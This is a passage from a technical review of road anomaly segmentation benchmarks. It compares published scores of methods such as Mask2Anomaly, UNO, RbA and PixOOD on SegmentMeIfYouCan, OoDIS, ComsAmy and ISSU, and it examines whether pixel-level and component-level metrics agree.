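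One summary figure in the paper is also wrong. The text states that maximized entropy "peaks at an AuPRC of 86%" and a component F1 of 49%, but its highest mean component F1 on the two new test sets is 54.2%. The sentence may be left over from the preprint, which has the same wording and gives the method a component F1 of 48.5% on RoadObstacle21. A less likely explanation is that someone copied the wrong table column, since the method's mean sIoU in the anomaly track is 49.2%.

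## Later scores and the datasets built to correct what remained

The best published methods now have an AuPRC above 95% on each track, about ten percentage points more than maximized entropy had in 2021. That leaves little room for improvement by this measure. Component scores leave much more room, but several recent papers don't report them.

### Results on the hidden labels

*LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) compares its method with ten others on the benchmark's test sets. The method adds a small branch for unknown objects to a frozen segmentation network. Its training data includes more than 6,000 Cityscapes pictures in which the researchers moved ordinary background objects onto the road. They did this because a method that only looks for unfamiliar textures may miss a traffic cone in the lane, where it is dangerous, rather than at the roadside, where it is harmless.

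The table gives test scores in percent for selected methods, with maximized entropy for comparison. Most of the pixel-level figures come from Mu and colleagues, and the component scores come from other papers. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Method | Anomaly AuPRC | Anomaly FPR95 | Anomaly component F1 | Obstacle AuPRC | Obstacle FPR95 | Obstacle component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized entropy | 85.5 | 15.0 | 34.5 | 85.1 | 0.8 | 54.2 |
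| Mask2Anomaly | 88.7 | 14.6 | – | 93.3 | 0.2 | 69.8 |
| ContMAV | 90.0 | 2.7 | 63.6 | – | – | – |
| UNO | 96.3 | 2.0 | – | 93.2 | 0.2 | – |
| Shoeb and colleagues | – | – | – | 92.0 | – | 78.4 |
| MultiShiftSeg | 91.9 | 4.9 | – | 95.3 | 0.07 | – |
| UEM | 95.6 | 4.7 | – | 94.4 | 0.10 | – |
| OoDDINO | 85.6 | 7.7 | – | 94.5 | 0.05 | – |
| LARAD | 96.6 | 2.5 | – | 90.6 | 0.07 | – |

LARAD has the highest AuPRC in the anomaly track, but it leads UNO by only 0.3 points, and UNO has the lower FPR95. In the obstacle track, MultiShiftSeg has the highest AuPRC in the table, but it may no longer hold the record, because Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, claim a new state of the art on that track. Leaderboard entries without a paper could score even higher.

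Results copied from other papers need some caution. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios*, give the same four pixel-level scores for Mask2Anomaly and write that the benchmark's organisers calculated them. But for RbA, Mu and colleagues list an obstacle AuPRC of 91.8%, while Shoeb and colleagues list 95.1%. The two papers probably refer to different versions of the method, and the 3.3-point difference is larger than most gaps between leading methods.

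FPR95 still separates methods in the obstacle track, even though all the values are now small. Maximized entropy's FPR95 of 0.8% corresponds to a precision of about 27% when it finds 95% of the obstacle pixels. The same calculation gives 59% for Mask2Anomaly and 81% for LARAD. LARAD is therefore much more precise than Mask2Anomaly at this recall, although its AuPRC is almost three points lower.

### Results on labelled images

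Many papers also report results on the few labelled images. These results can be misleading even for the obstacle track, where scores on the 30 labelled images were quite a good guide to how the 2021 methods ranked.

Xia and colleagues tested two versions of RPL, a method that adds a small trainable module to a frozen segmentation network. One uses an additional training technique called CoroCL, and the other uses their own technique, DiffEEL, which trains on objects made by an image generator and combines two measures of the network's uncertainty.

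| Method | AuPRC, 30 labelled images | AuPRC, obstacle test set | FPR95, 30 labelled images | FPR95, obstacle test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPL with DiffEEL | 97.3% | 84.5% | 0.10% | 0.80% |
| RPL with CoroCL | 96.9% | 85.9% | 0.09% | 0.58% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 92.8% | 93.3% | 0.19% | 0.20% |

The order by AuPRC is exactly reversed. Both versions of RPL score higher than Mask2Anomaly on the labelled images but more than seven points lower on the test set. DiffEEL does slightly worse than CoroCL by both measures on the hidden obstacle labels, although Xia and colleagues write that it generalises well on all benchmarks.

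A high score on the older public data doesn't guarantee a high test score either. PixOOD looks for unusual pixels in the features of a general-purpose network. Mu and colleagues list its average precision as 96.4% on Road Anomaly but 68.9% on the anomaly track, although the two sets share 32 images. The figures may come from different versions of PixOOD, so the gap isn't necessarily due to the images.

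It is sometimes unclear which images a score refers to. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an AuPRC of 92.8% and an FPR95 of 2.9% on the anomaly track, and describes both as close to those of an earlier method, Maskomaly. But Mu and colleagues give Maskomaly's test FPR95 as 6.9%, so the two papers may have used different images. The table of test results therefore omits the newer method's scores.

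### What the component scores add

Shoeb and colleagues report that, in the obstacle track, RbA scores higher than their own method on AuPRC but far lower on component F1. Mask2Anomaly falls between them on both measures, so the two measures rank the three methods in opposite orders. A developer who chose by AuPRC alone would pick the method whose masks score worst on component F1.

Component F1 doesn't separate every pair of methods. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) introduces VL-Anomaly, which builds on Mask2Anomaly, and reports an obstacle F1 of 70.1%, against 69.8% for Mask2Anomaly. With 388 obstacles, a difference of 0.3 points is too small to show that either method is better. In the anomaly track, VL-Anomaly's F1 of 48.7% is the highest only among the methods the paper compares, although the paper presents it as the best result. If 48.7% is a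 test score, it is about 15 points below ContMAV's.

On the anomaly-track leaderboard of November 2023, ContMAV, the method introduced in *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity*, came first by mean component F1 but fourth by AuPRC, the benchmark's other main measure. It also came first by FPR95 and mean PPV, but sixth by mean sIoU. Its predicted regions contained few normal pixels, but they covered the true anomalies less completely than those of some other methods.

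The gaps in the table therefore matter. Mu and colleagues evaluate LARAD by average precision, FPR95 and the area under the ROC curve, none of which measures how many objects it misses. LARAD leads the anomaly track by AuPRC, but it could be the best or only average at component level.

### OoDIS and individual objects

The original labels treat touching objects as one component. *OoDIS* instead outlines each anomalous object separately in RoadAnomaly21, RoadObstacle21 and the test part of Fishyscapes Lost and Found. The combined test set has 787 images. Another 100 labelled images from Fishyscapes are public, but the test labels remain private.

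The old masks often joined several objects into one component. In the same 100 images of RoadAnomaly21, *OoDIS* labels 739 objects where the old masks had 262 components. Some scenes contain a flock of several dozen sheep.

For RoadObstacle21, the count rises from 388 to 557, but that comparison is less clear because *OoDIS* uses 412 images, while the original test set has 327. The difference of 85 matches the number of extra images of night scenes and snowstorms, so *OoDIS* almost certainly includes them. If those images contain as many components on average as the others, the old rule would give about 489 components for all 412 images, and more than half of the increase may come from the added images.

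Scoring also now requires each prediction to match a single object, and it uses ordinary IoU, which penalises merging objects. Each prediction has a confidence value. For a given IoU threshold, the evaluation lowers the required confidence step by step and computes the area under the resulting precision-recall curve over objects. The main score is the mean of this area over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. It is also called average precision, but it counts objects instead of pixels. *OoDIS* adapts it to include objects as small as 10 pixels.

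The first evaluation covered three methods. UGainS starts from RbA's anomaly scores and uses a general-purpose segmentation network to outline the object at selected points. Mask2Anomaly groups neighbouring flagged pixels. U3HS, which uses no outlier data, groups pixels in uncertain regions by their learned features.

| Method | RoadAnomaly21, all thresholds | RoadAnomaly21, threshold 0.50 | RoadObstacle21, all thresholds | RoadObstacle21, threshold 0.50 |
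|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGainS | 11.4% | 19.2% | 27.2% | 46.5% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 4.8% | 9.0% | 17.2% | 28.4% |
| U3HS | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Mask2Anomaly has a pixel-level AuPRC of 88.7% on the same photographs in the anomaly track, so a method can find most anomalous pixels and still be almost useless for locating individual objects. Merging can't be the only reason for its low scores, because RoadObstacle21 has only about 1.4 objects per image and Mask2Anomaly still reaches just 28.4% there at the most lenient threshold, compared with a component F1 of 69.8% under the original rules. The new evaluation also uses stricter outlines, confidence values and the harder extra images.

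The contrast between the two sets is better evidence that crowds are a problem. All three methods score lower on RoadAnomaly21, even though its objects are larger, which normally makes them easier to outline. At a threshold of 0.50, UGainS scores 46.5% on the other set and 19.2% on RoadAnomaly21.

The overall ranking also depends on the mix of object sizes. Averaged over the three datasets, UGainS has a higher average precision than Mask2Anomaly for objects below 1,000 pixels (8.5% against 1.3%) but a lower one for objects above 10,000 pixels (17.4% against 32.2%). The ranking also depends on how *OoDIS* combines the datasets. It weights them by their number of images, so RoadObstacle21 has 52% of the weight and crowded RoadAnomaly21 only 13%.

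These results show that the original scores do not reveal poor separation of objects. *OoDIS* argues in its introduction that a car needs this separation to predict and plan, but does not test this claim in its experiments.

Newer methods make separating objects easier. SAFe divides each photograph into segments with SAM3, a general-purpose segmentation network, and averages its anomaly scores within each segment. It can then treat each segment as a separate object without further training. Delić and colleagues claim that it also achieves the best results on *OoDIS*.

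### ComsAmy and bad weather

The main test sets of SegmentMeIfYouCan cover few difficult weather conditions, so Xia and colleagues collected 468 web photographs for the ComsAmy dataset. Of these, 250 were taken in clear weather and 218 in rain, fog, frost, blizzards, sandstorms or at night. The researchers count 48 types of anomaly in the dataset, compared with 26 in RoadAnomaly21, and seven kinds of landscape, including deserts and polar regions.

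The labels again have three values, but the rule for an anomaly is more explicit. An object has to meet three conditions:

1. It belongs to none of the 19 Cityscapes classes.
2. It is in the driving area or could move into it.
3. It is large or heavy enough for a collision to affect the car.

An object that meets the first condition but not both of the others is labelled void. A billboard beside the road fails the second condition, and a small twig fails the third. In SegmentMeIfYouCan, labellers had to make such decisions without a written limit on size or danger. Under the new rule, they still have to guess from a photograph how heavy an object is and whether it could move.

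Xia and colleagues kept AuPRC and FPR95 but dropped the component scores. Anomalies in their data cover 13% of the image on average, about as much as in RoadAnomaly21, so their results provide little evidence of how methods perform on small objects.

Six methods have scores on both the anomaly track's hidden labels and ComsAmy. The table shows the two with the highest AuPRC on ComsAmy:

| Test images | Mask2Anomaly, AuPRC | RPL with DiffEEL, AuPRC |
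|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 88.7% | 84.1% |
| ComsAmy, clear weather | 68.9% | 72.5% |
| ComsAmy, bad weather | 47.3% | 54.7% |
| ComsAmy, all images | 60.7% | 66.1% |

FPR95 also rises. For Mask2Anomaly, it goes from 14.6% on the anomaly track to 60.2% on all of ComsAmy, and for RPL with DiffEEL, from 12.8% to 38.8%.

Bad weather explains only part of the drop in scores on ComsAmy. Mask2Anomaly loses about 20 points between the anomaly track and ComsAmy's clear-weather images, almost as much as it loses between clear and bad weather. The new dataset must be harder for other reasons, such as its landscapes, objects or labelling rule. The comparison between clear and bad weather also doesn't isolate the effect of weather, because the two groups of images show different places and anomalies. A controlled test would need photographs of the same objects on the same road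 in both conditions.

Xia and colleagues also break the results down by type of weather. RPL and Mask2Anomaly perform fairly well at night and in frost and fog, but poorly in rain, blizzards and sandstorms. The 218 images cover six conditions, an average of only 36 each, so the differences between conditions are uncertain.

BDD-Anomaly already included snow, rain and night, so Xia and colleagues overstate ComsAmy's novelty when they call it the first anomaly benchmark with diverse weather. ComsAmy's contribution is to combine such conditions with a much larger variety of unknown objects.

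### ISSU and training data from the same streets

A low score in the anomaly track can mean that a method fails to recognise unknown objects or that the whole scene is unfamiliar. To separate these causes, researchers need training images from the same kind of streets as the test images. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, CVPR 2025) provides such images for roads in India.

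Their dataset, ISSU, has 3,436 training images and 762 validation images without anomalies. The first test set, called Static, contains 980 images collected in the same way. The second, Temporal, consists of 103 short video clips from a dashboard camera, with labels for 1,140 of its 21,118 frames.

The labels cover the 19 Cityscapes classes as well as anomalies, so the same masks can test the recognition of known and unknown objects. An anomaly must lie on the road or within two metres of it, which includes objects at the road's edge that the obstacle track leaves out. Laskar and colleagues also count deep potholes as anomalies. Motor rickshaws are labelled void because they are common in India but have no Cityscapes class. The evaluation ignores anomalies smaller than 7 × 7 pixels.

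Laskar and colleagues tested leading methods from the SegmentMeIfYouCan leaderboard after training them on either ISSU or Cityscapes. They also scored the same photographs twice, over the whole scene and over only the road and the anomalies. The table gives AuPRC first and FPR95 second. All the ISSU results are for the Static set. For those results, UNO, RbA and Mask2Anomaly used outlier data, while PixOOD didn't.

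| Method | SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | ISSU training, whole scene | Cityscapes training, whole scene | Cityscapes training, road only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 96.3% / 2.0% | 71.4% / 3.0% | 55.5% / 92.9% | 66.3% / 90.8% |
| RbA | 90.9% / 11.6% | 79.1% / 3.9% | 56.4% / 80.7% | 76.1% / 68.9% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 88.7% / 14.6% | 32.0% / 66.9% | 37.5% / 79.8% | 63.3% / 45.8% |
| PixOOD | 68.9% / 54.3% | 20.3% / 39.4% | 11.4% / 73.7% | 92.3% / 5.1% |

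AuPRC on ISSU is not directly comparable with AuPRC on the anomaly track, because random scores would give only about 2.4% on the whole scenes of ISSU's Static set, compared with 14.4% on the anomaly track. FPR95 doesn't have this problem. UNO has an FPR95 of 3.0% on ISSU when trained on images from Indian roads, close to its result on the anomaly track, but when trained on Cityscapes it has to flag almost the whole scene to find 95% of the anomaly pixels.

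This confirms that unfamiliar surroundings can ruin a method's results, but not that they did so on the anomaly track. UNO has an FPR95 of 2.0% on that track's web photographs, which come from many countries, so the surroundings can't have hurt its results much. The streets in ISSU are far more crowded, and that may matter more than the change of country.

Mask2Anomaly is an exception, since its AuPRC is slightly higher with Cityscapes training. Laskar and colleagues ran it with a smaller network than they used for the other mask-based methods, which may explain its weak results but not why the matching training images did not raise its AuPRC.

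The 2021 evaluation did not establish whether the two tracks differ because of their photographs or because of their tasks. The last two columns show that the task does affect which method is best. Both use ISSU, with the same photographs and training, and differ only in the area scored. PixOOD ranks last over the whole scene, where it flags many scattered pixels on buildings and other road users, but first on the road, where it separates obstacles from asphalt very well.

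Labels for known classes also make it possible to measure how much anomaly detection reduces segmentation accuracy on those classes. For UNO trained on Cityscapes, the mean IoU over the known classes is 68.1% if the evaluation leaves the anomalies out. When UNO flags enough pixels to find 95% of the anomaly pixels, the mean IoU falls to 12.0%, because UNO marks most of the ordinary scene as unknown. After training on ISSU, it falls only from 73.7% to 68.4%. SegmentMeIfYouCan can't measure this effect because its masks combine all known classes into one label.

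### Light, video and object size

Poor light has a smaller effect on AuPRC in ISSU than bad weather has in ComsAmy. RbA, trained on ISSU with outlier data, has an AuPRC of 79.6% on daylight images and 75.4% on images taken at night, at dawn, in rain or in fog. Its FPR95, however, rises from 3.4% to 74.4%, so it still finds most anomalies but misses a few almost completely. More than a fifth of ISSU's training images show difficult light, which probably limited the drop in AuPRC.

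The low-light group of the Static set has only 132 images, and at least one of its published results looks wrong. UNO and EAM, a method that scores whole masks, have identical AuPRC, FPR95 and component F1 values to two decimal places. This makes the comparison of lighting conditions less reliable than the comparison of training sets.

On the video frames, results are worse even with ISSU training. UNO's FPR95 rises from 3.0% to 89.7% and RbA's from 3.9% to 29.4%. Laskar and colleagues attribute this to the cheaper camera, which probably explains much of the difference, but the clips also show different streets and objects. The video set has about 11 labelled frames per clip, so it has some of the repetition that weakened Lost and Found. The evaluation scores each frame separately and doesn't measure how early a method detects an object or whether it keeps tracking that object.

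ISSU's results by object size support the complaint that small anomalies are harder. On the Static set, UNO's component F1 is 28.5% for the smallest objects, 77.8% for large ones and 68.3% for very large ones. PixOOD beats RbA on the smallest objects, 22.4% to 11.9%, but loses on the largest, 20.3% to 69.9%. A test set with mostly large anomalies, such as RoadAnomaly21, therefore favours methods like RbA that work with whole regions.

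Laskar and colleagues also criticise the older datasets for showing simple, uncluttered scenes, which they call "mostly toy-like". They rate each dataset's clutter in words, from "none" to "high", but don't measure how much it affects the scores. ISSU provides stronger evidence for the effects of training data, scored area and object size than for the effect of clutter.

### Whether component F1 repeats average precision

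If a method's component F1 could be predicted from its pixel-level average precision, the benchmark wouldn't need both. Laskar and colleagues tested this by fitting a straight line through the two scores of each method. The quality of the fit is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is a method's component F1, $\hat{y}_i$ the value that the line predicts from its average precision, and $\bar{y}$ the mean F1. A value of 1 means that all points lie on the line, and zero means that the line predicts no better than the mean.

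The supplement to *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* reports $R^2$ values of 0.837 and 0.857 for the two test sets and concludes that the scores are highly correlated. It suggests this is because ISSU contains anomalies of many sizes.

Readers can check these values against the published whole-scene results with ISSU training. Those results give 0.86 for the Static set and 0.84 for the video frames if PEBAL trained with outlier data is left out, and 0.61 and 0.69 if it is included. PEBAL has an average precision of 64.5% on the Static set but a component F1 of zero, presumably because something went wrong when its masks were made. Excluding it is reasonable, but the supplement doesn't mention doing so.

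Even without PEBAL's failed entry, the correlation mostly reflects the gap between poor methods and good ones. On the Static set, three methods have an average precision of about 20% or less and a component F1 of 2% or less. Six others have an average precision between 69.9% and 79.1%. A line through two groups this far apart fits well, but among the six better methods alone, $R^2$ is only 0.04.

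UNO has the highest component F1 of the six, 27.7%, but only the fifth-highest average precision. RbA with outlier data has the highest average precision and an F1 of 20.2%. On the road alone, PixOOD and UNO have similar average precision, 93.1% and 94.0%, but component F1 scores of 27.9% and 41.5%. Average precision is enough to identify a weak method, but a developer choosing between strong ones also needs component F1.
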